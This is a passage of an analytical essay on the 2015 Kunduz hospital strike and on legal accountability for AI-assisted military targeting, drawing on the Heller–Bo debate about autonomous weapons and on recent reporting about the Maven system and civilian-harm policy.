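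This counts against the promise that AI would make strikes safer, but it does not show that AI caused the increase. Comparing the periods before and after the software arrived cannot separate its effect from those of other changes, such as more strikes or looser rules. Conditions in Somalia were already permissive. Colin Carroll, who led Maven's integration, described Somalia as "more of a free-for-all" than better-known American conflicts of the time. To isolate the software's effect, researchers would need to know which strikes it assisted and compare them with similar strikes it did not assist.

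Shabibi also describes one strike in which the software's role is clearer. During the 2019 raid on the Islamic State leader Abu Bakr al-Baghdadi in Syria, Maven detected a vehicle that American personnel had missed, and the ground commander called in an attack that killed two men and tore off the arm of a third, Barakat, who said they were farm labourers on their way home. The US military rejected the claim of civilian harm. If Barakat is right, the software correctly detected a vehicle that people then mistook for a threat. Better detection would not have saved anyone, and Maven's detection gave the commander a target he would otherwise not have had.

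The software's role is less clear in a more recent case. *When Algorithms Accelerate War, What Happens to Human Judgment?*, published by the Canadian think tank CIGI, cites an investigation by The Independent and Airwars into the death of Abdul-Rahman al-Rawi, a 20-year-old student killed by a US strike in Iraq in 2024. He is the first publicly known victim of a strike in which officials acknowledged AI-assisted targeting. That acknowledgement alone does not establish whether the software proposed the wrong target or people misread a correct result. Investigators could distinguish these errors at Kunduz because they had a recording of what the crew said as the camera moved from one building to the other.

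## Who was held responsible, and what does that imply for weapons that use AI?

The US military disciplined 16 service members over the Kunduz strike and charged none of them with a crime. It reasoned that people who did not know they were attacking a hospital had not committed a war crime. That reasoning matters for weapons that use AI, because a soldier who trusts a computer's choice of target may not know what the target is either.

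### A strike without authority

The rules of engagement in Afghanistan in 2015 were narrower than the law of armed conflict. According to the Bangor Daily News (2016), they allowed an airstrike only to protect American forces and their allies. The crew watched the hospital for 68 minutes and saw no hostile act or sign of hostile intent. The ground force commander said he had heard machine-gun fire in the area, but the investigators judged his account implausible and found that he had "willfully violated" the rules.

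The ground force commander would have broken the same rules of engagement even if the gunship had hit the intended target, the NDS facility. Those rules allowed a strike only to stop an attack, and the Afghan convoy he wanted to protect was in no danger. Striking the facility would quite possibly have been lawful if the Taliban were really inside, because under the law of armed conflict a building that fighters use as a headquarters is generally a lawful target even when nobody is shooting from it.

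Hitting the hospital also broke the law of armed conflict, which requires attackers to distinguish civilian objects from military ones. The investigators found that the ground force commander and the aircraft commander had both failed to do this, though each had a duty to know what he was attacking and the means to find out. The aircraft commander had two conflicting positions for one target and a crew member who doubted the choice. The ground force commander could have asked Bagram to check the target against the no-strike list. Campbell called the strike "a tragic but avoidable accident caused primarily by human error" (*Human error largely to blame for MSF hospital attack, US investigators say*).

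The law also requires attackers to cancel or suspend an attack, even after firing has begun, once it becomes clear that the target is not a military one. A single phone call may not make that clear, but the gunship kept firing for about 18 minutes after MSF's first warning.

### Reprimands and retraining

Campbell dealt with the 12 of the 16 who were still in Afghanistan, including a general. According to U.S. Central Command, his measures ranged from counselling and retraining to letters of reprimand and removal from command, and five people had to leave the country. He referred five cases to General Joseph Votel, then head of US Special Operations Command. The two groups add up to 17 because both include one officer whom Campbell had removed from command and sent home.

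Votel acted on four of the five cases. He issued letters of reprimand and admonishment and had boards review whether three aircrew members should keep their flight certification. The fifth person received a written reprimand from the commander of Army special operations and had to requalify in their specialty. A reprimand can end an officer's chances of promotion, and the services could still discharge people. Nonprofit Quarterly's *Pentagon Deems MSF Hospital Bombing Not a War Crime* confirms that no criminal charges followed.

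The commanders chose administrative measures because the errors were unintentional and equipment failures had contributed to them. This seems to conflict with the finding that the ground force commander wilfully broke the rules of engagement. The two are consistent if "unintentional" refers only to hitting a hospital, but then the commanders' reasoning does not explain why he faced no charge for the breach he did intend. American military law punishes disobeying a lawful order, neglecting a duty and some negligent killings. None of these offences requires proof that the accused knew the building was a hospital.

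There is a reasonable case for leniency, because the soldiers had been fighting for nearly five days and the people who carried out the strike were affected by others' earlier failures. That could justify a light sentence, or a decision not to prosecute after a criminal inquiry. But the Army's inquiry was administrative. Kaymak Avci reports that Donna McKay of Physicians for Human Rights argued that "mere reprimands" were no substitute for a full criminal investigation, and that the attack could have been a crime even if it was a mistake.

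### Does a war crime require intent?

Campbell concluded that some personnel had failed to comply with the law of armed conflict, but he did not conclude that they had committed war crimes. U.S. Central Command said the term is "typically reserved for intentional acts", such as deliberately targeting civilians or protected sites. The Intercept's *Pentagon Denies War Crimes Allegations in Kunduz Hospital Killings* (2016) objected that the International Red Cross definition also covers reckless violations, and that the state of mind a prosecutor must prove varies with the crime.

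International Criminal Court law is close to the American position. As Coco explains, the court's statute generally requires intent and knowledge. For the crime of attacking civilians, the accused must have meant civilians to be the object of the attack. The court's judges have inferred this intent from indiscriminate attacks, but the accused must at least have been aware that civilians were in the targeted area. The Kunduz crew saw people in the compound and believed it was a Taliban site. On the published evidence, a prosecution under this test would very probably fail.

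Coco discusses a proposal to count wilful blindness as knowledge. A person is wilfully blind if they realise that something is probably true and avoid confirming it so that they can deny knowing. That does not describe the crew, who kept asking whether they had the right building. It fits the ground force commander a little better, since he authorised fire on a place he could not see. But nothing published indicates that he suspected it was a hospital, and the court's judges have not adopted the proposal.

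Recklessness is easier to prove. The Red Cross commentary on Additional Protocol I, a 1977 treaty on the conduct of war, describes a reckless person as one who, "without being certain of a particular result, accepts the possibility of it happening". The international tribunal for the former Yugoslavia also accepted recklessness as sufficient for the crime of attacking civilians. A prosecutor in the Kunduz case would have needed to rely on customary law, because the United States never ratified the treaty and it covers wars between states.

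Under that test, the aircraft commander could have been at some risk of conviction, because he knew of doubts about the building and gave the order to fire anyway. His best defence would be that he had asked for confirmation, received it, and so no longer believed there was a serious chance of error. A court would have to decide whether the repeated "affirmative" had settled his doubts or whether he had taken it as permission to ignore them. The ground force commander had less excuse for his certainty, since he could not see the building and the investigators did not believe his account of the threat. But a prosecutor would still have to show that he recognised the risk of hitting civilians and accepted it.

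The investigators' wording does not meet this standard. Saying that someone had the duty and the means to know amounts to saying that they should have known. That describes negligence, and the Red Cross commentary excludes ordinary negligence. Critics are right that the lack of intent did not settle the legal question, but the published findings do not establish a war crime even under the broader definition. A criminal investigation could have examined what each commander actually believed when the firing began.

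### The inquiry MSF asked for

On 7 October 2015, four days after the strike, MSF called for the International Humanitarian Fact-Finding Commission to investigate. Additional Protocol I created the commission to examine alleged violations of the law of war. According to *An environment conducive to mistakes*, the commission reports its findings to the parties and recommends ways to comply better with the law. It could have questioned Afghan and American witnesses without answering to either government.

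The commission confirmed the next day that MSF had contacted it. It could not investigate without the consent of the states involved, and the United States and Afghanistan never gave theirs. The commission can investigate when governments cooperate. In May 2017 it announced that it would lead a forensic investigation in Luhansk, in eastern Ukraine.

Votel gave Doctors Without Borders (MSF) a two-hour spoken briefing the day before the American report came out, but MSF says it could not read the report until everyone else could. *Answers to MSF's Questions in Response to the U.S. Military Investigation* (2020) later gave unofficial answers to some of MSF's questions. It was written by a former Army lawyer who had prepared training about the strike for other military lawyers, had talked to many former colleagues who advised commanders after the attack, and was writing a critical assessment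 of the official investigation. Such an account can add useful knowledge, but it cannot replace an inquiry with the power to compare witnesses' statements.

### Would autonomous weapons make this worse?

Critics of autonomous weapons warn of an accountability gap, in which no person can fairly be held responsible for a weapon's attack that would otherwise be a war crime. The usual definitions of war crimes do not cover an attack that nobody intended or foresaw. An obvious reply is that a human crew killed 42 people at Kunduz and no one faced a criminal court.

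The legal scholar Kevin Jon Heller makes the general form of this reply. Heller (2023) challenges what he calls anthropocentric critiques of autonomous weapons, those that object to the weapons because they are not human. His argument about accountability, as Marta Bo sets it out in a response, runs roughly as follows:

1. Human soldiers misidentify targets because of bias, emotion and the pressure of circumstances.
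2. Autonomous weapons would be free of these limits and so would misidentify fewer targets.
3. Criminal law already excuses honest mistakes. A soldier who attacks a vehicle genuinely believing it to be an enemy tank is not a war criminal, and neither is one whose normally reliable missile malfunctions.
4. A gap created by autonomous weapons should therefore worry people only if it is larger than the one that exists with human soldiers.

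"Larger" can refer to the number of deaths for which nobody can be held responsible, or to their share of all deaths. Suppose, as a made-up example, that human crews mistakenly kill 100 civilians and courts could fairly hold someone responsible for 20 of the deaths, leaving 80 for which nobody answers. If autonomous weapons killed 50 and nobody could answer for any of them, the number of such deaths would fall from 80 to 50, but their share would rise from 80 to 100 per cent. People who care mainly about saving lives will prefer the outcome with autonomous weapons, but those who think each bereaved family is owed a responsible person may not. They will also worry that armies have less reason to improve when nobody answers for mistakes.

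Bo (2025), in *Countering the “Humans vs. AWS” Narrative and the Inevitable Accountability Gaps*, accepts that an accountability gap already exists and thinks it is wider than Heller describes, but she disputes the rest of Heller's argument. Armies mostly combine people with AI, so comparing a human soldier with a machine misdescribes how they will fight. She also doubts that machines are more accurate than people. A test result may not carry over to a new battlefield, states have not agreed how many errors are tolerable, and there are no good statistics on human errors for comparison. People also build their own biases into software when they choose and label its training data.

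Bo mainly objects that errors in such systems are linked, so nobody can sort them cleanly into human and machine errors. She concludes that the law should adapt to this instead of treating the gap as inevitable. Heller closed the debate with *The Fetishization of “the Human” in the Critique of Autonomous Weapons* (2025), and the title gives no sign that he had changed his mind.

Bo does not mention Kunduz, and the examples she takes from Heller are hypothetical, but the case bears on both arguments. It supports Bo on linked errors, since a badly aimed camera led people to search in the wrong place and a computer then stored their wrong choice. It supports Heller's third premise only in part. The hospital's attackers made an honest mistake about the building, but investigators could say who had done what, and found that one of the attackers had knowingly exceeded his authority. The lack of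 charges was at least partly a decision by senior officers. A government could reverse a policy of leniency more easily than it could prosecute someone for an attack that no person chose or could have foreseen, so the record of unpunished human mistakes makes the existing gap look more fixed than it is.

### When software supplies the target

Most military AI in use today proposes targets, and people make the decision. If such a system had shown the Kunduz crew the hospital labelled as a Taliban headquarters, and they had no reason to doubt the label, they would not have been reckless even on the broader definition, because they could not have foreseen the error. Coco argues that operators who did foresee a possible mistake, and had grounds for caution, could be liable. Operators may therefore be harder to convict the more they over-trust the software.

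Operators' grounds for caution depend heavily on how much they see and for how long. Bo cites reporting by +972 Magazine on Lavender, an Israeli system that marks people as suspected militants. One source said that staff spent about 20 seconds on each target before authorising a bombing, mainly to check that the person was male. The Kunduz crew had roughly 200 times as long. They saw a second building and noticed that nobody appeared armed, and in 20 seconds they would have had far less reason to doubt the target.

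A commander should not be able to remove everyone's criminal responsibility by giving the staff less time to think. The natural remedy is to ask who approved the 20 seconds, who knew the software's error rate and who kept its data current. Bo expects prosecutions to depend increasingly on failures to supervise and on whether a risk was foreseeable, and asks whether programmers and the officials who review new weapons could also be liable. She also warns against blaming whoever was nearest to the event. In some aviation accidents, investigators still held pilots responsible even though automated systems had taken over much of the flying.

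The Kunduz case shows why omissions are hard to punish. No one had been assigned to act on MSF's coordinates, and a court can hardly convict someone of neglecting a duty they were never given. An army that uses targeting software would need to name beforehand the officer who checks how old the data is and the officer who can stop the system.

Investigating a similar strike that used AI would require more than a cockpit recording. The Kunduz crew spoke their doubts aloud, so the tape preserved much of their reasoning, but an operator who clicks "approve" leaves no such record. Investigators would need to know which version of the software was running, what data it used, when those data were last updated, which alternatives it ranked lower, and exactly what the operator saw and opened. Without these records, they could not tell whether the operator ignored a warning or never received it.

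### What a state owes without a guilty soldier

A state is responsible under international law for what its armed forces do, even when they exceed their orders. Nobody has to prove that a particular soldier had a guilty mind. The United States could therefore be responsible for the attack on the hospital even if no one had committed a crime, and the same would hold if its forces had used an autonomous weapon. In principle, state responsibility fills much of the gap left when no individual is criminally liable, because the state must make full reparation for an unlawful attack.

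In practice, victims have few ways to enforce that obligation. American law largely bars claims for damage done in combat. After Kunduz, the United States offered condolence payments of $6,000 for a death and $3,000 for an injury, and approved $5.7 million towards rebuilding the hospital. At that rate, payments for all 42 deaths would total $252,000. Condolence payments can help a family, but they are not legal compensation. The payer sets the amount and admits no legal fault, and victims gain no right to see the evidence, which is much of what MSF had asked for.

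A compensation scheme with fixed amounts and no need to prove fault would suit AI-assisted strikes, since families could claim without working out whether a person or a program caused the error. It would not deter reckless commanders unless the payments came out of their own budgets or harmed their careers.

### From the Kunduz reforms to 2026

Campbell ordered several changes to operations in Afghanistan. The most concrete was to load the no-strike database onto aircraft before takeoff. JURIST (2016) reports that Ash Carter, the defence secretary, sent a memorandum directing further steps to prevent a repeat. The Department of Defense went further in 2022, issuing a department-wide plan to reduce and respond to civilian harm, and made much of it standing policy the following year. In March 2025, however, news organisations reported that the Pentagon was moving to close the offices set up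 to carry out the plan.

The military use of AI has grown quickly. In March 2026 the Pentagon made Palantir's Maven Smart System, which analyses intelligence to identify possible targets, a permanent programme. *America's AI War Has No Civilian Stop Rule* (2026), an opinion article by Brian Hudson, reports that Maven supported almost all of the 13,500 American strikes in Iran. An initial military inquiry found US forces likely responsible for a February 2026 strike on a girls' school in Minab. Iranian authorities reported at least 155 deaths. By July the Pentagon had published no final conclusion and had not disclosed what part, if any, AI had played. After the Kunduz strike, it published its findings within seven months, with many redactions.

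States have a duty to investigate possible war crimes by their own forces. But if officials treat a strike as an honest mistake from the outset, they may never open the criminal inquiry that could test whether it was one. Hudson proposes a rule that does not depend on whether officials think the strike was a mistake. Credible evidence of grave civilian harm would lead to the AI system involved being suspended from comparable missions, an independent review and a public explanation. During the suspension, however, troops might fall back on a worse method, as the Kunduz crew did when they stopped trusting their coordinates. The review should therefore quickly compare the system with whatever would replace it.

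Congress has so far considered a more modest change. The House Armed Services Committee's defence bill for the 2027 fiscal year would extend the Pentagon's AI policy to software that influences planning, target development and recommendations to attack. Hudson points out that the bill would not automatically pause a system after a disaster or guarantee the public an answer.
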